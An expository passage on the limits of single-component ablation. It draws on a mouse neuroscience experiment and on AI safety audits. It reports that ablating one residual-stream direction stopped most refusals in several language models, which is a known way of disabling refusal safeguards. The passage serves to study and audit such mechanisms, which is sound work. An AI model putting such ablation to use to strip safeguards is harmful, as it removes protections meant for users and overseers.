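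Removing one component at a time can also miss a mechanism that has a backup. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain area that helps mice prepare movements. When researchers briefly silenced the area on one side of the brain, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the mouse had to move. Someone who tested only one side might have concluded that preparing movements didn't depend on this area.

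In safety audits, too, it is easier to show that a mechanism exists than that it doesn't. In five models that refused most harmful requests, He and colleagues needed only 120 to 200 trials to show that removing one direction from the residual stream would stop more than 90% of refusals. To show that another model has no such direction, a researcher would have to rule out infinitely many candidates, and the lack of a refusal feature in one sparse dictionary rules out very few of them.
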